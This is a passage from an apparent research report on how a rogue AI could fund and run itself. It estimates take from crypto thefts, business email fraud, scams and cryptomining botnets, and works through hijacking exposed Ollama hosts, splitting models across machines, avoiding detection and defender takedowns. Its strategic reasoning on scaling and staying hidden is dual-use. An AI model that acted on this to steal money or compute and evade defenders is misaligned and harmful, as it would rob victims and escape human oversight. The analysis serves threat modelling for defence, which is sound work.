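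Most soft targets would keep their place in a ranking by wealth, however. A valuable system has a limited number of administrators, suppliers and keys, while hundreds of millions of home computers and cameras lead to nothing of much value. The ranking is therefore about right for the typical soft target but can be badly wrong for a few. As the worked example showed, one of these may be enough to change a capability threshold.

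The thefts from METR and the Mexican developers seem to have taken little skill, and the sums involved would keep a large model running for several weeks to a year. Reaching Bybit's $1.5 billion and Hugging Face's servers took professional hackers or a leading AI model. In these cases, easy access lowered the capability threshold much more clearly for an AI that only has to survive than for one that needs thousands of chips.

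A ranking for setting thresholds would have to rate each valuable system by the difficulty of the easiest route into it. It would also go out of date quickly, because a single employee can create a new route by storing a password in the wrong place.

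## When many small gains add up

A rogue AI that doesn't find a rich, weakly defended target or a way to reach one could still rob or take over thousands of poor ones. The total gain would depend on how unequally money and computing power are spread among them.

### Unequal targets and the Pareto distribution

Economists often describe wealth and company sizes with a Pareto distribution. If the poorest target holds m, the share of targets that hold more than x is

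(m ÷ x)^α

The tail index α determines how quickly targets become rarer as the amount they hold increases. If α is 2, targets that hold at least ten times as much are a hundred times as rare, but if α is 0.5, they are only about three times as rare.

If N targets are ranked from richest to poorest, the target at rank i typically holds about m × (N ÷ i)^(1/α). Suppose there are 10,000 targets and the poorest holds $1.

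| | Tail index 0.5 | Tail index 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Richest target | $100 million | $100 |
| All 10,000 targets | $164 million | $19,900 |
| Share of the richest target | 61% | 0.5% |
| Share of the ten richest | 94% | 2.5% |
| Share of the poorer half | 0.006% | 30% |
| Share of the richest if there are 100,000 targets | 61% | 0.16% |

With an index of 0.5, an AI that robbed the 5,000 poorest targets would get $10,000 out of $164 million. Perfectly protecting the 100 richest targets would put 99.4 percent of the money out of reach. With an index of 2, the same precaution would protect only 9 percent, and an AI could get most of the money by robbing large numbers of ordinary targets.

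As the number of targets grows, what happens to the richest one's share of the total depends on whether the index is above or below 1. Above 1, the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of targets, so the richest one's share shrinks towards zero. Below 1, the richest target's holdings grow as fast as the total, so it keeps its share. At exactly 1, its share shrinks only from 10 percent with 10,000 targets to 8 percent with 100,000, and the richest 1 percent of the 10,000 still hold more than half the money. The fall is similar at an index of 1.1, from about 7 percent to 5.

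Real targets follow this pattern only roughly. No target can hold more money than exists, and when the index is low, a single exceptional target can multiply the total.

### How unequal thefts are

Thefts from cryptocurrency companies and projects look like the case with a low tail index. Global Ledger's *NEW REPORT* counts 224 hacks in the first half of 2026, with losses of $1.32 billion. Three of those hacks account for 63.9 percent of the losses, which fits a tail index of about 0.65.

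Losses were just as uneven in November. Coin Insider's *PeckShield Reports $268.8M in November Crypto Hack Losses* attributes about 68 percent of them to two of the month's 64 major incidents. In the larger one, attackers got into the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa through an outside supplier's platform and took an estimated $133 million.

These figures describe what thieves took, which depends on their skill as well as on what the victims held. The Coldcard thefts better show what ordinary holders have, because one flaw exposed all the wallets regardless of how rich they were. Jacobs reports that two further waves of theft brought the number of emptied addresses to 4,585. The first wave took about $58,700 per address and the later ones about $5,400, so the 26 percent of addresses emptied in the first wave supplied 79 percent of the money. If the first thief chose the richest addresses,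 the index is about 1.2.

That is only one set of victims, who were probably richer than most holders, and some owned several of the addresses. But it suggests the number of victims matters more in thefts from individuals than in thefts from companies.

### Small thefts and fraud

Thieves took $713 million in 158,000 thefts from personal cryptocurrency wallets in 2025, according to Chainalysis figures in The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* (2025). That is about $4,500 per theft. The amount stolen was less than half that of 2024, although Fortune (2025) reports that the number of thefts had roughly tripled since 2022.

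Business email fraud brings in far more per victim. A criminal poses as a manager or supplier, often from a hijacked email account, and asks an employee to pay a false invoice or send money to a new bank account. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 24,768 complaints about this fraud and losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. It lists phishing separately, with many more complaints and much smaller losses.

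The last two columns below show how many average cases would pay for a year of computing at $3 per H100-hour, if the AI could spend everything it stole.

| Crime in 2025 | Cases | Average loss | Cases to run Kimi K3 | Cases to rent 5,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $1,130 | 560 | 117,000 |
| Theft from personal wallets | 158,000 | $4,500 | 140 | 29,000 |
| Business email fraud | 24,768 | $123,000 | 6 | 1,070 |

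Small thefts could support an AI that only has to keep itself running. *Several EVM-compatible Crypto Wallets Drained, Losing $107K, Reports Expert* (Akolkar, 2026) describes a thief who took less than $2,000 from each of many wallets. The $107,000 total would pay to run Kimi K3 for two months.

Renting 5,000 H100s would require far more crime. The AI would have to commit about 18 percent as many wallet thefts as all the world's thieves did in 2025, or 4 percent as many email frauds as the FBI recorded. The email frauds look more achievable, but most victims pay by bank transfer, so more than a thousand payments would have to get past the banks, and the AI would need people or companies to receive them. According to Fortune, the wallet theft count also includes physical attacks on owners, which a program could not carry out.

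Scams that persuade people to send cryptocurrency bring in more than either. ForkLog (2026) reports that they took at least $14 billion in 2025, and that the average victim's loss rose from $782 to $2,764. At that average, $14 billion is about five million losses. Many of the scammers work for the gangs in Southeast Asia, which need large workforces to reach so many people.

Even the combined losses from all these crimes are small compared with the cost of competing with a leading laboratory. The FBI recorded $20.9 billion in losses from every kind of internet crime in 2025, enough to rent a little over half as much computing power as Colossus 2 has for a year.

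### What hijacked computers earn

Criminals have long combined hijacked computers into networks called botnets, which they control as a group. According to Herley, a thousand hijacked machines sold for $100 to $180 in 2010, and a botnet that sent a third of the world's spam that year apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. At today's prices, $2.7 million would pay for about four years of running Kimi K3, but only a week of renting 5,000 H100s.

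Mining cryptocurrency later gave botnet owners another source of income, which researchers can measure because some mining pools publish what they pay each wallet. *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (2019) traced payments to at least 2,235 criminal campaigns that mined Monero, a cryptocurrency designed so that ordinary processors can mine it efficiently. Together the campaigns had earned about 741,000 monero, worth $58 million.

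The ten most successful campaigns earned more than all the others combined, which fits an index of about 0.87 or lower. About 99 percent of the campaigns earned less than 100 monero, or roughly $7,800 at the study's average price. Some of the most profitable campaigns used only a few versions of their malware, so high earnings did not require many versions.

Each machine in a large botnet can earn very little. The Hacker News reported in 2021 that the Crackonosh malware had infected 222,000 Windows computers in three years and mined about $2 million worth of Monero. That is about $9 per computer, or $3 a year. The whole botnet earned about $670,000 a year, only slightly more than it costs to rent the three servers that can run Kimi K3.

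Newer mining software doesn't seem to have changed this much. Flare's *KATREUS Miner* reports that the developer of one program claims 5,000 infected computers can earn $100 to $200 a day. Sellers have reason to exaggerate, but even this claim comes to only 2 to 4 cents per computer per day. The entire botnet would earn enough to rent between one and nearly three H100s.

Some criminals have responded by looking for better machines. One group disguised its mining software as hardware testing and maintenance tools, which owners of powerful graphics cards are likely to download. According to The Hacker News, this is a way to find computers worth more to a miner than those an indiscriminate attack would infect.

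### Adding up exposed hosts

The 5,000 dependable Ollama hosts that SentinelLABS identified are a useful test of how much computing power scattered machines could provide. Nobody has measured their hardware, so the calculation needs an assumption. Suppose that each one has a tenth of an H100-equivalent, about what a powerful gaming card of the RTX 3090's generation provides. Then

5,000 × 0.1 = 500 H100-equivalents

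Renting as much computing power as the 5,000 hosts have would cost about $13 million a year, so it is worth having. But Colossus 2 has 2,950 times as much, so it could do a year of the hosts' work in about three hours.

An AI would need 50,000 hosts like these to reach the 5,000 H100-equivalents in the earlier worked example. All 23,000 persistent hosts would supply only 2,300 H100-equivalents, and many of them are probably weaker than assumed.

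The total depends heavily on whether the hosts include a few powerful machines. If 50 of the 5,000 hosts were servers with eight H100s each, those 50 would have 400 H100-equivalents, almost as much as the other 4,950 together. An AI that found them could ignore the rest and still have nearly half the total. Those servers would also be far more useful to it, because computing power spread over thousands of gaming cards is hard to combine.

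### Memory and slow connections

Ten graphics cards with 8 gigabytes of memory each have 80 gigabytes in total, as much as an H100, but none can run a model that needs 20 gigabytes on its own. The AI can run ten copies of a smaller, less capable model, or split the larger one across several machines.

A common way to split a model across several machines is to give each one some of the model's layers, the successive stages of calculation that produce a token. Each machine runs its layers and sends the result to the next. The results are small enough to send over a home connection, but every token has to pass through all the machines in order.

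Running Kimi K3 would take about sixty gaming cards. If each card is in a different home and a message takes 50 milliseconds to travel from one to the next, the delays add up to 3 seconds per token. A reply of 1,000 tokens would take 50 minutes, and an agent that produced 100,000 tokens while working on a break-in would need three and a half days. Inside a data centre, the same messages take a tiny fraction of a millisecond.

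People have made this work with smaller models. Petals, a free system released in 2022, lets volunteers run a model together over the internet. Its developers ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on consumer graphics cards at about one token per second. Software can also predict several tokens ahead and check them together, which takes fewer trips around the network.

The delay matters less if the AI has many separate tasks. The sixty machines could work on sixty texts at once, each at a different stage, and produce about 20 tokens a second in total. That would be fast enough to write scam emails in bulk, but too slow for an agent trying to stay ahead of defenders who are cutting off its access.

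Unreliable machines are a further problem. SentinelLABS's dependable hosts were available 87 percent of the time. If sixty such hosts go offline independently, all of them will be available at once only about 1 time in 4,000. The AI would therefore need spares that already held parts of the model. Otherwise, each replacement would have to download about 23 gigabytes, which takes half an hour on a 100-megabit-per-second connection.

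Training a model is harder than running one. The usual method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a single 24-gigabyte card can fully train a model of at most about 1.5 billion parameters. Machines that train copies of the same model must also keep exchanging updates. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, one full update is 54 gigabytes. Sending it would take six hours over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second, and about one second over a 400-gigabit data-centre link.

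Researchers have found ways for machines to exchange updates less often during training. In 2023 Google DeepMind presented DiLoCo, a method in which each group of machines trains separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges. The company Prime Intellect used a version of it in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on machines across three continents. This shows that the machines don't have to be in one building, but it is weaker evidence that consumer hardware would work, because the participants used servers with eight H100s each.

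Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks and receiving scores, is better suited to scattered machines. Much of the work is generating practice answers, which a machine that can hold the whole model can do alone. Prime Intellect trained the 32-billion-parameter INTELLECT-2 this way in 2025, with outside contributors supplying computers. A rogue AI might use hijacked machines similarly to improve a fairly small model. It would still need well-connected chips to update the model using the answers, and a way to send each new version to all the machines.

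### Rivals, detection and shared flaws

A rogue AI would have to compete with criminals for exposed machines. In October 2026 The Hacker News reported that criminals had infected more than 3,400 servers with software called PoeLLM, which looks for exposed AI systems and uses them to mine cryptocurrency and infect more machines.

Losses of this kind multiply. Suppose that 30 percent of the 5,000 hosts have enough memory for the AI's model, that they are available 87 percent of the time, and that a rival uses half of each one's capacity. The 500 H100-equivalents then shrink to

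500 × 0.30 × 0.87 × 0.50 = 65

The memory and rivalry figures are invented, but they show how a few moderate obstacles can remove seven-eighths of the total.

The chance that somebody discovers the operation also rises with the number of hosts. Suppose that each host has a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of leading a security researcher to the AI. The chance of discovery within a month is then less than 0.1 percent with three hosts and 78 percent with 5,000. Herley similarly argues that mass attacks are so visible that they alert both defenders and rival criminals.

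Some large botnets have nonetheless lasted for years. Crackonosh spread for about three years before researchers publicly described it, so the daily chance of discovery per machine can be much lower than 1 in 100,000, at least for a quiet cryptocurrency miner.

Once researchers understand a botnet, they may be able to disable much of it at once. SecurityBrief US's *Akamai tool disrupts cryptominer botnets, cutting USD $38K* explains how Akamai, an internet services company, did this to criminal miners. Many botnets send their results to a mining pool through a shared relay. Akamai submitted invalid results through the relay until the pool banned it, which cut off all the infected machines without anyone having to clean them. One botnet that Akamai stopped had been active for six years and had about as much computing power as the KATREUS developer claims for 5,000 computers.

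A rogue AI could avoid using a single relay by letting its copies work independently. But copies that can't coordinate can't share one large model or pool their earnings, so the AI would lose some of the benefit of having many machines.

Attackers that rely on a shared flaw have a similar weakness. *Redis Cryptomining Botnet Compromised 3,562 Servers, Exposed by the Operator's Own Files* describes a 2026 botnet that had four methods of attack, only one of which worked at scale. Two of the others failed in all 2,810 attempts. If the owners of Redis servers, a common type of database server, had blocked the one method that worked at scale, the botnet would have had almost no way to grow.

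The open Ollama hosts are also very similar. SentinelLABS found the same compressed model format on 48 percent of them and warns that a flaw in how such models process text could affect much of the network at once. An attacker could use such a flaw to take over many hosts together, but could lose them just as quickly if the flaw were fixed.

For an AI that needs a minimum number of machines, losing them together is much worse than losing them one by one. If each of 5,000 machines has an independent 1 percent chance of being fixed in a given month, the AI loses about 50 a month and can replace them. If they all depend on one flaw that has a 1 percent chance each month of being fixed everywhere, the average loss is still 50 a month, but the AI has about an 11 percent chance of losing everything within a year. In practice, the AI would probably keep some machines, because many owners install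 updates late or never, and a fix may not remove an intruder already on a machine.

### What AI labour changes

AI can take over most of the correspondence that fraud requires, and criminals already appear to profit from this. The average loss in the 22,364 complaints that the FBI labels as AI-related was about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints.

Crypto Valley Journal reports a larger difference among cryptocurrency scams. Operations that had paid sellers of AI services took in $4,838 a day, compared with $518 for others. At $3 per H100-hour, $518 is slightly too little to rent one eight-chip server for a day, while $4,838 is enough to rent eight. Part of the difference may exist because gangs that are already large and successful are more likely to buy AI services. The FBI's sample may also be unusual, because victims can't report AI that they didn't notice.

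AI labour also makes it easier to manage thousands of different machines, to find a separate flaw in each one, as Guan and colleagues' worm did, and to replace machines lost when their owners repair them. Fixing a shared flaw therefore protects defenders less.

More labour does not add memory to a graphics card or shorten the time a message takes to cross an ocean. Better software can reduce both problems, but scattered gaming cards will remain slower than the same amount of computing power in one building. Banks can still reverse payments, and criminals with their own AI will compete for the same victims and hosts. Detection could become easier or harder, since an AI can hide more carefully while defenders use AI to search for it.

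How much cheap labour adds to the total also depends on the tail index. If cheap labour makes it profitable to rob the poorer half of the targets as well as the richer half, the total rises by about 42 percent with an index of 2, but hardly at all with an index of 0.5. The Coldcard thefts suggest an index of 1.2, which gives a rise of about 12 percent. An AI would gain more from the many moderately wealthy people whom criminals have never had time to attack.
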